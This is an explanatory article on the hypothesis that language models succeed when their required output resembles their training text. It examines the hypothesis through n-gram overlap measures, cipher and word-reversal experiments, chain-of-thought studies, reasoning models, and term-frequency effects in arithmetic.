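# The n-gram similarity hypothesis: does a language model succeed because its output resembles its training text?

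## What the hypothesis says and how it can be tested

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. According to the n-gram similarity hypothesis, a model succeeds when the text it must produce resembles sequences in the text it was trained on, and fails otherwise, whatever the task. An n-gram is a short run of consecutive words. The hypothesis's name is only a description. The closest name in print is the "similarity hypothesis", which *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (Yauney, Reif and Mimno, 2023) uses for the common assumption that a task is easier for a model when the task's data look more like the model's training data.

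The hypothesis bears on whether people are right to treat test scores as evidence of skill. If a model succeeded only because its output resembled its training text, a high score in arithmetic would mostly reflect which sums appear often in that text.

### Tokens, training and prediction

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common word like "cat" is usually one token, while a rarer one like "corrugated" may be two or three. Developers collect an enormous body of text, the training text, cut it into tokens, and train the model on it by next-token prediction. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. To write something new, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text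 and repeats.

Most models in everyday use have had more training than that. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on example requests and good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning on problems with correct answers produces reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. This is awkward for the hypothesis because no human wrote the attempts that reinforcement learning rewards, so a reasoning model may have been trained on sequences that a search of the training text would not find.

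The oldest way to predict the next word needs no neural network. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, so a 3-gram has three. An n-gram model, an idea that Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, traces back to Shannon, uses only the last n − 1 words and simply counts:

P(next word, given the last n − 1 words) = (occurrences of the whole n-gram) ÷ (occurrences of its first n − 1 words)

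Take a toy training text of three sentences:

- the cat sat on the sofa
- a dog slept on the red rug
- she washed the mat

The pair "on the" occurs twice, once before "sofa" and once before "red", so a 3-gram model gives each of those words a probability of one half. Whether the sentence began with a cat or a dog doesn't affect the prediction, because the model uses only the previous two words. In Hanada's example, a 3-gram model given "London is the biggest city in" uses only "city in" to predict the next word, and may well continue with "India".

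### Measuring resemblance

The same three sentences illustrate how researchers measure overlap, which is the share of a text's n-grams that also occur in the training text. The new sentence "the cat sat on the red mat" has seven words, so it has five 3-grams.

| 3-gram | In the toy training text? |
|---|---|
| the cat sat | yes |
| cat sat on | yes |
| sat on the | yes |
| on the red | yes |
| the red mat | no |

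The overlap is 4/5, or 80%, but it depends heavily on n. The same sentence scores 5/6 with 2-grams and 1/3 with 5-grams.

"A dog slept on the sofa" scores 100% on 3-grams even though the toy text does not contain that sentence, so high overlap does not mean copying. "One feline rested upon some crimson carpet" scores zero but means much the same as the sentence about the red mat. A text like this, which has the same content as another but shares few or no n-grams with it, is a semantic duplicate, and counting n-grams understates how closely the two resemble each other. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues note that n-gram overlap is the most common definition of whether a text belonged to a training set, and they found that models can complete texts that count as absent under that definition.

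Neural networks make this gap matter. They represent each word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Hanada points out that this partly gets around the rarity of exact matches. A neural model can in principle treat "feline rested" much like "cat sat", which an n-gram model cannot do.

Besides overlap, researchers can measure output probability, which is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of ordinary text, whatever the question was. "The cat sat on the sofa" has a high output probability and "sofa the on sat cat the" has a very low one, though either could be the right answer to some puzzle. Task frequency is a separate measure of how often people carry out a given kind of task in the training text. It also matters whether researchers compare the question or the answer with the training text. Strictly, the hypothesis concerns the answer,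 but Yauney and colleagues mostly measured the test questions and applied only one of their measures to the correct answers.

### Why "seen word for word" cannot be the criterion

Even an ordinary sentence can be missing from a very large body of text, which rules out the crudest reading of the hypothesis, that a model can produce or handle only sentences that occur in its training text. In December 2023 Hanada searched Google for "I was born in Yokohama and went to a high school in Tokyo" and found no exact match, although nearly four million people live in Yokohama and Tokyo has more than 400 high schools. "I was a panda" had 851,000 matches, but "I believe I was a panda" had five, of which only two were independent. Because matches become rare so quickly as the wording gets longer, Hanada puts the largest workable n for a counting model at 4 or 5.

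An invented word allows a stronger test of the hypothesis. Suppose someone defines a "fnurzle" as an object that is pink, round, made of glass, noisy, 2.5 inches in diameter, corrugated and sparkly, and then asks a model what will happen if they let go of one in their living room. One model answered that the fnurzle would likely shatter, possibly with some noise, and that the pieces might scatter. The training text is very unlikely to have contained that question. There are about 2 × 10^17 ways to choose seven properties from a list of 1,000, and a training text of a hundred trillion tokens made up entirely of such combinations would hold fewer than one in ten thousand of them.

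So models respond sensibly to strings that almost certainly never occurred before, which rules out word-for-word copying as the explanation. But the fnurzle example does not rule out more careful versions of the hypothesis. "Made of glass" and "in my living room" are common phrases, so many of the question's short n-grams will be familiar, and explaining what happens to a dropped glass object is a common task.

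### Three versions and their predictions

Three different claims tend to travel under the same name.

The strong string version is that success depends only on how closely the required output resembles the training text, whatever the task. The graded string version is weaker: among cases of the same task, accuracy rises with resemblance. The task version is that a model succeeds only if its training text included enough similar tasks, even if they were worded quite differently.

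To tell them apart, an experimenter has to move the wording and the task separately.

| Version | Same task, less familiar wording | Equally familiar wording, different task | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong string version | Success turns into failure | No change | Correct answers in strings unlike the training text, or failure where the right answer is a familiar string |
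| Graded string version | Accuracy falls by some amount | No prediction | Equal accuracy on likely and unlikely answers to the same task |
| Task version | Accuracy holds, provided the model can still tell which task it is | Accuracy falls if the new task is rare | Success at a task with nothing similar in the training text |

The graded string version and the task version can both be true. A model might be able to do a kind of task only if its training text included tasks of that kind, and still do it better when the answer is an ordinary sentence. A drop in accuracy on odd wording is therefore not evidence against the task version, unless accuracy drops so far that familiarity with the task seems not to have helped.

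Yauney and colleagues made both kinds of change with posts from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer forums. The easy task was to identify whether a post came from the bicycles forum or the theoretical computer science forum. Accuracy fell when they kept this task but translated the posts, which made the wording less similar to the mostly English training text. They then kept the wording about as familiar as before but changed the task to identifying whether a post was made before or after noon. Accuracy on this task was no better than guessing.

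The second result counts against the strong string version, at least when resemblance means the question's resemblance to the training text. It is much less informative about the task version, because a post about bicycle brakes may contain no clue to the time of day, in which case even a perfect reader would fail. The weakness of the translation result is that translation changes more than the strings, since training text with little French also contains few tasks in French. The versions are therefore harder to separate cleanly than they appear in the table, and Yauney and colleagues explicitly say that they have not disproved the hypothesis.

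### Who holds which version

The strong string version has more critics than defenders. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) argue against a closely related claim, that surface patterns, such as which tokens tend to occur near each other, ultimately explain everything a model does. They call this the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis and say that people often take the phrase "stochastic parrot" to imply it.

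The similarity hypothesis that Yauney and colleagues describe has two forms. In the first, tasks more similar to the training text should be easier. In the second, the same should hold for examples within a task, which is the graded string version with a wider choice of similarity measures. Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, use the same name and call it a "near truism" that models make predictions similar to their training data. They hold that similarity can explain a good deal of the variation in performance, given the right measure. But if researchers may keep trying measures until one fits, no result can count against this claim.

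François Chollet, who devised the ARC series of puzzle tests for AI, gave the best-known short statement of a related view. In February 2024 he wrote that language models "work via memorization and interpolation", where interpolation means filling in values between known points. He granted that this approach could be very useful for automating a known task that matches the training data, but he thought it could not adapt to novelty. His view is closer to the task version of the hypothesis than to either string version, because the task is what has to be familiar.

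The remark is now out of date. In January 2026 Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, named the "refinement loop" as the defining theme of 2025. In a refinement loop, a system works on one task at a time and improves its candidate solution over many rounds, which is already different from looking up an answer. Chollet still gave Fast Company his earlier explanation that models were failing at ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games without instructions, because they relied on "memorization and retrieval" and each game was unique. In September 2026 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reported that the same model reached 99.9% when it ran inside OpenAI's harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Changing the harness did not alter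 what the model had learned in training, so resemblance to the training text cannot by itself explain the 37-point gap. A defender of the task version of the hypothesis could still reply that OpenAI may have trained the model on similar games after the test came out, which outsiders cannot easily check.

A middle position, first published in 2025, is "context-directed extrapolation". In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) argue that a model solves tasks by extending tendencies it learned from its training text, which they call priors, and that the prompt selects which priors it uses. In a base model, which is trained only to predict the next token, examples in the prompt select the priors. After instruction tuning, a plain request is enough.

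In their simplest illustration, a base model receives the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =" and answers 12. It has picked up the rule from two examples: add the numbers, then add one. Under the strong string version, it should answer 11, since "8 + 3 = 11" must be far more common in print than "8 + 3 = 12". They also taught models an invented phrase, "winking at pringles", meaning "to indulge in frivolity", and the models could interpret new uses of it after a single definition.

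Bonial and colleagues cite work in which models read a sequence of random tokens containing A followed by B and, when A appears again, continue with B. Memory of the particular sequence cannot explain this. But models do it less well when the random tokens are rare in the training text. In this one small experiment, then, the strong string version of the hypothesis fails and the graded string version holds.

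Other support for the middle position is more indirect. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) instruction-tuned 90 models and found that each tuned model's performance across tasks correlated with its base model's performance when the base model was given examples in the prompt. They infer that the original training text limits both, but maintain that models extrapolate and do more than recall. The correlation suggests that instruction tuning adds less new ability than it appears to. It does not show that the limit comes from the training text, because they did not measure that text and a shared limit in the network's size or design would produce the same correlation.

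Bonial and colleagues say they would be wrong if a model could still apply a learned procedure to new problems when the prompt has been built to rule out any help from training priors. Their predictions are less clear. They predict, for example, that prompt changes that preserve the task's meaning should alter results more than changes that preserve the surface but disrupt the cue that selects the right prior. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, because if the cue selects the prior, disrupting it should affect results more. They restrict the claim to text-only models without tools, which excludes systems that run programs or check their own work.

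### The lookup-table theory and its escape clause

The boldest statement of the task version is *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (Cunningham, 2026), a short, unfinished essay from April. Cunningham proposes that a model will succeed at a task "if and only if" its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. He reasons that because models have more training data than people but generalise worse, they should be bad at rare tasks, and rarity should predict their failures better than it predicts people's.

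Cunningham's example compares chess with "chmess", which is chess with the rules slightly altered. A typical person might be somewhat better at chess, but on this theory a typical model will be far better at it, because so much of the model's skill comes from imitation. The two games share almost all their vocabulary, so the wording stays familiar and only the task becomes rare, as in the middle column of the table above. Cunningham reports no measurement of this example. It also illustrates a milder claim than the headline, since rarity could be an excellent predictor of failure without "if and only if" being true.

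Under the hypothesis's decomposition clause, a model can do a rare task if the task splits into common ones. Hardly anyone has asked for the product of 132 and 832 together with the capital of Bolivia, but multiplication and capitals are each common, and recent models can split the request into those two tasks. Cunningham uses the same idea, in a passage still marked for revision, to explain why models fail more often on tasks that take people a long time. Longer tasks have more parts, so they are more likely to contain a rare one. If each part had a 95% chance of being common, a ten-part task would have only common parts about 60% of the time, and a fifty-part task about 8% of the time.

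Without some such clause, the fnurzle alone would refute the theory. But the clause can also explain away almost any counterexample, because a defender can look at whatever a model achieves and find afterwards that it consists of familiar steps. A mathematical proof, for example, consists of familiar steps by definition if the steps are small enough.

The theory can be refuted because Cunningham credits models only with basic decompositions, and only with those rare tasks that split *easily*. Finding the split is itself a task, and it may be the rare and difficult part. If a proof takes 30 steps and each step offers 20 familiar moves, there are about 10^39 possible sequences, and the familiarity of the moves helps very little in choosing among them. Success on such a problem would count against the theory, but only if someone had written down, before the model answered, which subtasks are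 common and what counts as an easy split.

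## Ciphers and word reversal: the same task with likely and unlikely answers

The cleanest way to test the graded string version of the hypothesis is to keep the task the same and change only how ordinary the correct answer is. Simple ciphers make this possible. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z, so a shift of 1 turns "cat" into "dbu". The reader decodes the message by moving each letter back the same number of places, whether the message is a line from a newspaper or a string of nonsense.

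McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, applied this idea to ciphers and ten other tasks. The embers are the traces they expected autoregression, or next-token prediction, to leave in a model's other work. They predicted that a model would do better when the correct answer is likely text and, to a lesser extent, when the question is. They also predicted that it would do better on common tasks than on rare ones that are no harder. The prediction about answers is the graded string version of the hypothesis, with output probability in place of n-gram overlap. The prediction about common and rare tasks is a milder form of the task version.

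### The tasks and the sentences

McCoy and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. Most of the tasks can be solved by a short, fixed procedure, so a person who had mastered the procedure might be expected to do about equally well in both conditions.

| Task | What the model had to do | More familiar or less familiar | GPT-4, more familiar | GPT-4, less familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
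| Shift cipher | Move each letter back 13 places | Answer: ordinary or shuffled sentence | 51% | 13% |
| Reversal | Put a list of words in reverse order | Answer: ordinary or shuffled sentence | 97% | 53% |
| Pig Latin | Turn "ogsfray" back into "frogs" | Answer: ordinary or shuffled sentence | 83% | 28% |
| Article swapping | Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | Answer: ordinary or shuffled sentence | 83% | 2% |
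| Counting | Count the words or letters in a list | Answer: common or uncommon number | higher | lower |
| Acronyms | Join one letter from each word | Task: first letters or second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Linear function | Multiply a number and add another | Task: Celsius to Fahrenheit or an arbitrary formula | 33% | 0% |
| Sorting | Put a list of words in order | Task: alphabetical or reverse alphabetical | 80% | 32% |
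| Birthdays | Give a public figure's date of birth | Question: famous or obscure person | 99% | 23% |
| Multiplication | Multiply two three-digit numbers | Question: digits or words in alternating capitals | 46% | 17% |
| Keyboard cipher | Replace each letter with its right-hand neighbour on a keyboard | No comparison | 0% | – |

The sentences needed to differ in probability and in as little else as possible. For the ciphers and word reversal, McCoy and colleagues began with 100 sentences from articles that Global Voices, a news site, published in June 2023. They chose sentences in which GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, gave no word a very low probability. They then had another model, RoBERTa, replace words one at a time with unlikely words of the same length, and kept versions that were still grammatical. Finally they shuffled those altered sentences, leaving only the first and last words in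 place. One sentence went through these stages:

- likely: "Are they now building a bridge of their own?"
- less likely: "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"
- unlikely: "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

All three sets averaged 98.7 characters and 19.7 tokens. GPT-2's average log probability for the answers fell from −58 to −86 to −145, with more negative numbers meaning less likely text. The enciphered versions that the model had to read barely differed, at −303, −305 and −307. The shuffled set is especially useful because it contains the same words as the set before it. A letter-by-letter decoder would do the same work on both, and the sets differ only in which words are adjacent, which is what n-grams measure.

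Language models read tokens, so they might fail at ciphers because they don't know which letters each token contains. McCoy and colleagues tested this by asking both models to spell 1,000 words that are each a single token. GPT-4 spelled 99.9% correctly and GPT-3.5 spelled 99.8%. Common words are easier to spell than the fragments that enciphered text breaks into. But the three sets broke into almost the same number of fragments, about 46 or 47 per sentence, so this difficulty can't explain a difference between the sets.

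### Why a likely answer should help

A cipher has one right answer, so it ought to be irrelevant how common that answer is in English. McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why it matters anyway. They treat the model's job as finding the output with the highest probability given the input. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) ÷ P(input)

P(input) is the same for every candidate answer, so the best candidate is the one with the largest value of

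P(input | output) × P(output)

P(input | output), called the likelihood, measures how well a candidate fits the cipher text. P(output), called the prior or output probability, measures how likely the candidate is as ordinary text. If the model had learned the cipher perfectly, every wrong candidate would have a likelihood of zero and be ruled out, however high its prior. If the model's likelihoods are slightly off, several candidates remain possible, and the prior can determine which one the model outputs.

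Suppose a message ends "a bridge of their bjy", where the last word is enciphered with a shift of 13. The correct last word is "owl". The tempting wrong answer is "own", which would be "bja" in the cipher. The numbers below are invented.

| Candidate for "bjy" | Prior | Likelihood, perfect decoder | Product | Likelihood, slightly faulty decoder | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| owl (correct) | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.9 | 0.00045 |
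| own | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The faulty decoder favours "owl" by 90 to 1 based on the letters alone, but it still answers "own" because "own" is 200 times more likely after "a bridge of their". If the cipher text had been "bja", the same decoder would have preferred "own" by 0.09 to 0.000005, or 18,000 to 1. The same small fault therefore leads to a wrong answer only when the correct word is unlikely.

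The argument also covers rare tasks. A model with less practice at a task will have less accurate likelihoods, so the prior will determine its answer more often. The string effect and the task effect therefore have a common cause and should interact, with a likely answer partly making up for an unfamiliar task. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that a model literally computes the two factors. They add in the later journal version that any system that models text would probably be sensitive to text probability, whether or not it predicts one token at a time.

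### What happened when the answers became less likely

GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% on likely sentences to 13% on shuffled ones when decoding, and from 97% to 53% when reversing word order. These drops are good evidence for the graded string version. The reversal result is also evidence against the strong string version, because GPT-4 correctly produced more than half of the shuffled sentences, which were about 20 tokens long. A model whose success depended only on familiar output should hardly ever have done that.

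The article-swapping result is more dramatic but harder to interpret, because the question and answer share nearly all their words in the same order, so an unlikely answer comes with an unlikely question. McCoy and colleagues ran extra experiments and concluded that the unlikely answer was probably responsible for the lower accuracy. The effect was small for acronyms, where every answer was a real word. GPT-4 scored 76% when it had to spell out a common word and 67% when it had to spell out a rare one.

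These experiments use GPT-2's probabilities as a proxy for resemblance to GPT-4's training text, which OpenAI has not published, rather than measuring n-gram overlap directly. The proxy is reasonable for comparing sentences with shuffled words, but it would be less convincing for finer differences.

McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each likely sentence to make it grammatical but odd, then enciphered the result. When decoding it, both models gave the original, more likely sentence more often than the correct one. For example, GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted" in "their names were chanted for security reasons", and turned "a bridge of their owl" into "a bridge of their own".

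With a shift of 10, which is rare, GPT-4's answers often had almost nothing to do with the message. In one case it replaced a sentence about a university professor with the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". We would expect this from the Bayesian argument if the model can barely decode the message, because the likelihoods of different answers are then nearly equal and the answer depends mostly on the prior.

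General word frequency does not explain every error. Given "This decision was influenced by the political climate" encoded with a shift of 2, GPT-4 produced a sentence about decryption and a programming language, even though "decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision". The instructions had mentioned ciphers and decoding, and their vocabulary apparently carried over into the answer. Probability still plays a part, but the relevant probability depends on the whole prompt, and counting the answer's n-grams in the training text would not measure it.

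Counting tasks gave a similar result, with numbers as the answers instead of sentences. GPT-4 answered 30 when given 29 letters to count. Its accuracy at counting words correlated more strongly with how often a number appears in web text (0.84) than with the number's size (0.70).

### Likely and unlikely questions

GPT-4 scored 21% when encoding likely English sentences in the shift-13 cipher and 11% when encoding shuffled ones. In this task, the input varies in probability, but the output is always gibberish. The input's probability had no significant effect on GPT-4's performance on reversal, Pig Latin or acronyms.

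A shift of 13 lets us compare the effect of a likely question with that of a likely answer, because 13 is half the alphabet and encoding and decoding are therefore the same operation. GPT-4 scored 51% when it had to turn gibberish into likely English and 21% when it had to turn likely English into gibberish. Reversal is also its own inverse, and GPT-4 scored 97% when the answer was the likely text and 86% when the question was. A likely answer evidently helps more than a likely question. Studies that compare only the questions with the training text, as Yauney and colleagues mostly did, may therefore be measuring the less important of the two.

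Birthdays are the exception because no procedure turns a name into a date, so a model without outside help can only give a birthday that it learned in training. GPT-4 gave the correct birthday for 99% of the most-mentioned people and 23% of the least-mentioned, although Wikipedia lists all their birthdays. McCoy and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 also handles the shift-13 cipher partly from memory, having learned the enciphered forms of particular words.

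### Common and rare versions of a task

McCoy and colleagues varied the task but kept the answers fixed by enciphering the same 100 likely sentences with every shift from 1 to 25. They also counted mentions of each shift in C4, a public collection of web text. The most common were 13 (used on internet forums to hide spoilers), 3 (used by Julius Caesar) and 1. GPT-4 scored 82% with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about 50% with a shift of 13. It scored 2% with a shift of 2 and below 3% with every other shift.

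This refutes the strong string version more directly than the shuffled sentences do, because the answers were identical. The task version explains the pattern, but difficulty does not, since a shift of 2 should be easier than a shift of 3. A defender of the string version could reply that the common ciphers also have familiar cipher text. For example, "gur", the shift-13 form of "the", must appear on many forums. If so, part of what looks like experience with a task is memory for pairs of strings, and this experiment can't separate the two.

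Acronyms are better evidence for the task version, because the model is unlikely to have memorised the pairs. The answers were the same words in both conditions, and the question words came from the same vocabulary. GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 76% with first letters to 3% with second letters. Linear functions gave a similar result. When the correct answers were the same numbers, accuracy was 44% for the temperature formula and 0% for the arbitrary one.

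The Pig Latin results are harder to attribute to either task frequency or string frequency. Speakers of this playground language move a word's opening consonants to the end and add "ay", but they disagree about words that begin with a vowel. "And" may become "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay". GPT-4 scored 42% when it translated English sentences into the most common of these variants and 23% with a rare one. McCoy and colleagues count this as an effect of task frequency, but the graded string version predicts the same result because the rarer variant also produces rarer strings. When GPT-4 translated back into English, where the answer is the same for every variant, the differences were not significant. McCoy and colleagues suggest that removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one, which is close to conceding that the strings matter.

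Sorting provides a control. C4 mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 scored 80% on the first and 32% on the second. For numbers, C4 mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80%. These counts are imprecise because they measure how often people mention a task, which is only roughly how often they do it. They also don't explain why GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, by far the most common shift in C4.

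### Other models and the objection about prompting

The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added Anthropic's Claude 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini 1.0. Across five tasks and five models, the models scored significantly higher when the answer was likely in all but two cases. Gemini scored 0% on the cipher for both likely and unlikely answers, and Claude 3 showed no significant effect on acronyms. All five models did much better with first-letter than second-letter acronyms, and better with alphabetical than reverse alphabetical order.

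Claude 3 was the hardest case for the task version to explain. Like every model except Gemini, its accuracy spiked at a shift of 13, but it also did well on some rare shifts, which McCoy and colleagues take as a sign of a more general method. Llama 3 did only slightly better on the temperature formula than on the arbitrary one, and the difference was not significant.

One objection is that these experiments asked for the answer straight away. People do not usually decode a sentence in their heads, and a model does better when it can write out its steps. McCoy and colleagues reply that they never claimed the tasks were impossible, only that one thing is harder than another for a language model, which can be shown by testing both under the same conditions. They add that finding the predicted difference in any setting supports their claim, even if accuracy is perfect in another.

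The reply works for the comparison. It also means that a score of 2% shows how GPT-4 did under one kind of prompt (its performance), not necessarily what it could do (its competence). A test would count against the claim if models made plenty of mistakes on it but did equally well on likely and unlikely text, although the last part of the reply sounds as if nothing could. Several of the tests with likely and unlikely questions came out that way, which is why McCoy and colleagues make a weaker claim about questions.

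McCoy and colleagues also tried prompts that asked GPT-4 for intermediate steps. Its decoding accuracy rose considerably, but it still did better with common shifts and likely answers. They report, from informal use only, that a version of GPT-4 that could run programs did much better on their tasks. The hypothesis barely applies to that case, since the program does the decoding.

### Where probability enters a chain of thought

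If the model writes down each decoded letter, it is hard to see how the likelihood of the whole word could still affect its answer. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) looked for the step where it does in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*. They used seven-letter strings of exactly two tokens, sorted by GPT-2's probability. The most likely group included "mariner" and "paywall", and the least likely included "xcbrouw". The prompt gave GPT-4 a worked example, and GPT-4 then decoded one letter per line before writing the whole word.

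With a shift of 13, GPT-4 got 70% of the likely words right and 26% of the unlikely ones. For 100 words in each condition, Prabhakar and colleagues also recorded whether the letters GPT-4 had written down were correct.

| Shift | Answer | All written letters correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Likely word | 26% | 53% |
| 4 | Unlikely word | 21% | 8% |
| 13 | Likely word | 16% | 70% |
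| 13 | Unlikely word | 16% | 26% |

GPT-4 wrote down the right letters about equally often for likely and unlikely words. Nearly all of the difference in accuracy arose in the last step, when it only had to join the letters it had already written. Prabhakar and colleagues give the example of a model that has written S, T, A, Z and might then answer "STAY". This corrects a mistake if the right answer was "STAY", but introduces one if it was "STAZ".

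GPT-4 reached the right likely word from wrong letters more often with a shift of 13 (55 of 100 cases) than with a shift of 4 (34 of 100). Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that with a shift of 13, the common cipher, GPT-4 can also recall the answer directly from the enciphered word. They also report that, across shifts in general, the final answers were less accurate than the written letters would have been if joined correctly, so the large gains in the table are not typical.

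In the statistical analysis, the answer's probability and the shift's frequency had separate effects on accuracy. Accuracy also fell as decoding required more steps through the alphabet, as it would in a system that makes occasional mistakes. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends.

Two variations of the experiment complicate an explanation based only on how familiar the strings are. In the first, the same problem used numbers in place of letters, so GPT-4 had to do the arithmetic of the shift on a list of numbers, and it scored nearly 100%. Arbitrary lists of numbers are hardly familiar text, although Prabhakar and colleagues did not measure their probability. GPT-4 could evidently perform the shift but had trouble doing it with letters. In the second variation, they told GPT-4 to work out each letter silently and write an asterisk in its place. Accuracy dropped to about the level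 of a prompt with no steps at all. Writing out the letters therefore helped GPT-4, even though its final answer did not always match them.

### What training for reasoning changed

OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, writes out its steps as a result of its training, without needing the kind of prompt that GPT-4 was given. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave a preview version of o1 a selection of the earlier tests.

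On the shift-13 cipher, o1 scored 92% on the most likely sentences and 47% on the least likely, while GPT-4 scored 51% and 13%. Whether o1 is less sensitive to probability depends on the measure. GPT-4 was about four times as accurate on likely answers as on unlikely ones and o1 about twice as accurate, but the gap in percentage points was larger for o1 (45 versus 38). Accuracy was also higher on likely answers in Pig Latin, article swapping and reversal.

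The effect of task rarity shrank much more. On acronyms, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. On the second-letter task, GPT-4 had scored 3%. o1 also scored similarly on the common and rare versions of the cipher, Pig Latin, linear functions and sorting. These results would be surprising if success required plenty of practice at each particular task. They are consistent with Cunningham's decomposition clause, though, because a second-letter acronym splits easily into spelling a word and picking out a letter, and a chain of thought lets the model do these steps one at a time. OpenAI's reinforcement learning may also have included puzzles of this kind, but OpenAI has not published the details.

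Near-perfect scores can hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse alphabetical order. They also compared a shift of 13 with the rare shift of 12 at each level of answer probability. o1 did about equally well with the two shifts on likely sentences, but did better with 13 on less likely and shuffled sentences. The Bayesian argument predicts this interaction, because weaker knowledge of the cipher matters less when the answer is likely.

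OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought but reported its length. The model typically used more tokens on problems with unlikely answers. It also used far more on the rare cipher and on second-letter acronyms than on their common counterparts, even though it was almost equally accurate on both. For Pig Latin, linear functions and sorting, it used almost the same number of tokens on the rare and common versions.

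McCoy and colleagues suggest that probability could still affect the model's answers in two ways. It could influence each token the model writes, as in GPT-4. It could also influence which line of reasoning the model follows, if the model tends to choose one that leads to a more plausible answer.

### Partial tests on later models

I found no rerun of the full set of *Embers* tests on models from 2025 or 2026. Two smaller studies each cover part of what a full rerun would.

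*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) compares ordinary English with made-up words such as "rakibo zlmqwe" in shift ciphers. When GPT-4o wrote out its work letter by letter, it decoded 100% of the English texts and 28% of the nonsense with a shift of 3. The scores were 80% and 40% with a shift of 6, and 68% and 32% with a shift of 9. Musawi and Lu think GPT-4o may have memorised the enciphered forms of common words. That is plausible for Caesar's shift of 3, but shifts of 6 and 9 are rare, so a preference for likely answers explains those gaps at least as well. Musawi and Lu don't report matching the English and nonsense for number of tokens, so some of the difference may come from nonsense words splitting into more tokens.

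Their tests of reasoning models were small, but the models' written reasoning shows the preference for plausible answers. When the correct answer was nonsense, QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, repeatedly wrote doubts about its decoded text and often reached its token limit without giving a final answer. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote that its result made no sense in English, though it did decode the one message they gave it. This fits the second route that McCoy and colleagues had proposed for o1, in which the model rejects correct work in its chain of thought because it looks wrong.

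Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, used the most likely group of words from Prabhakar's cipher test, with 25 words for each of the 25 shifts. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest effort setting, decoded 98.4% of them (615 of 625), and GPT-4o decoded 79.5%. With only ten errors, o3-mini cannot have done badly on most of the rare shifts, so the rarity of a cipher no longer mattered much when the answer was likely. Chen and colleagues left out the unlikely words, on which o1's accuracy had fallen to 47%, so their result does not show whether o3-mini had the same weakness.

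## Does overlap with the training text predict accuracy?

The cipher experiments could measure resemblance only indirectly, because GPT-4's training text is secret. Some other developers publish theirs, so researchers can count how often a word, number or phrase occurs in it. Much of this work uses the Pile, about 800 gigabytes of mostly English text on which the research group EleutherAI trained several open models. If even the graded string version of the hypothesis is right, these counts should predict which questions a model answers correctly. They predict accuracy well on trivia questions, but poorly or not at all on several other kinds of test.

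### Arithmetic with common and rare numbers

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often each whole number of up to six digits appears in the Pile, then gave arithmetic questions to three models trained on it. The largest, GPT-J, has six billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A typical question was "What is 23 times 18?", and most prompts began with a few worked examples.

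They summarised the effect of frequency as a performance gap:

gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of terms − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

A "term" could be the first number in the question, both numbers together, or the first number together with the correct answer. For the last two, they counted how often the numbers occur within five words of each other. These are GPT-J's results with two worked examples in the prompt:

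| Task | Average accuracy | Gap, first number | Gap, both numbers | Gap, first number and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 points | 79.3 points | 89.9 points |
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 points | 21.7 points | 21.9 points |

Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, a gap of 77.6 points means GPT-J got at most 22.4% of problems right with the rarest numbers. Even the rarest of these occurs millions of times in the Pile, so GPT-J was making errors on numbers it had seen in training.

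Common numbers may also be easier to work with. Small and round numbers occur often in print, and people also find them easier to multiply. Ranking numbers by frequency therefore partly ranks them by difficulty, and either could explain the gap in accuracy. Comparing 23 with 24 largely avoids this problem because they are almost the same size, and GPT-J's accuracy with them still differed by more than 20 points. The counting test by McCoy and colleagues also helps separate the two explanations, because frequency predicted GPT-4's accuracy better than size did.

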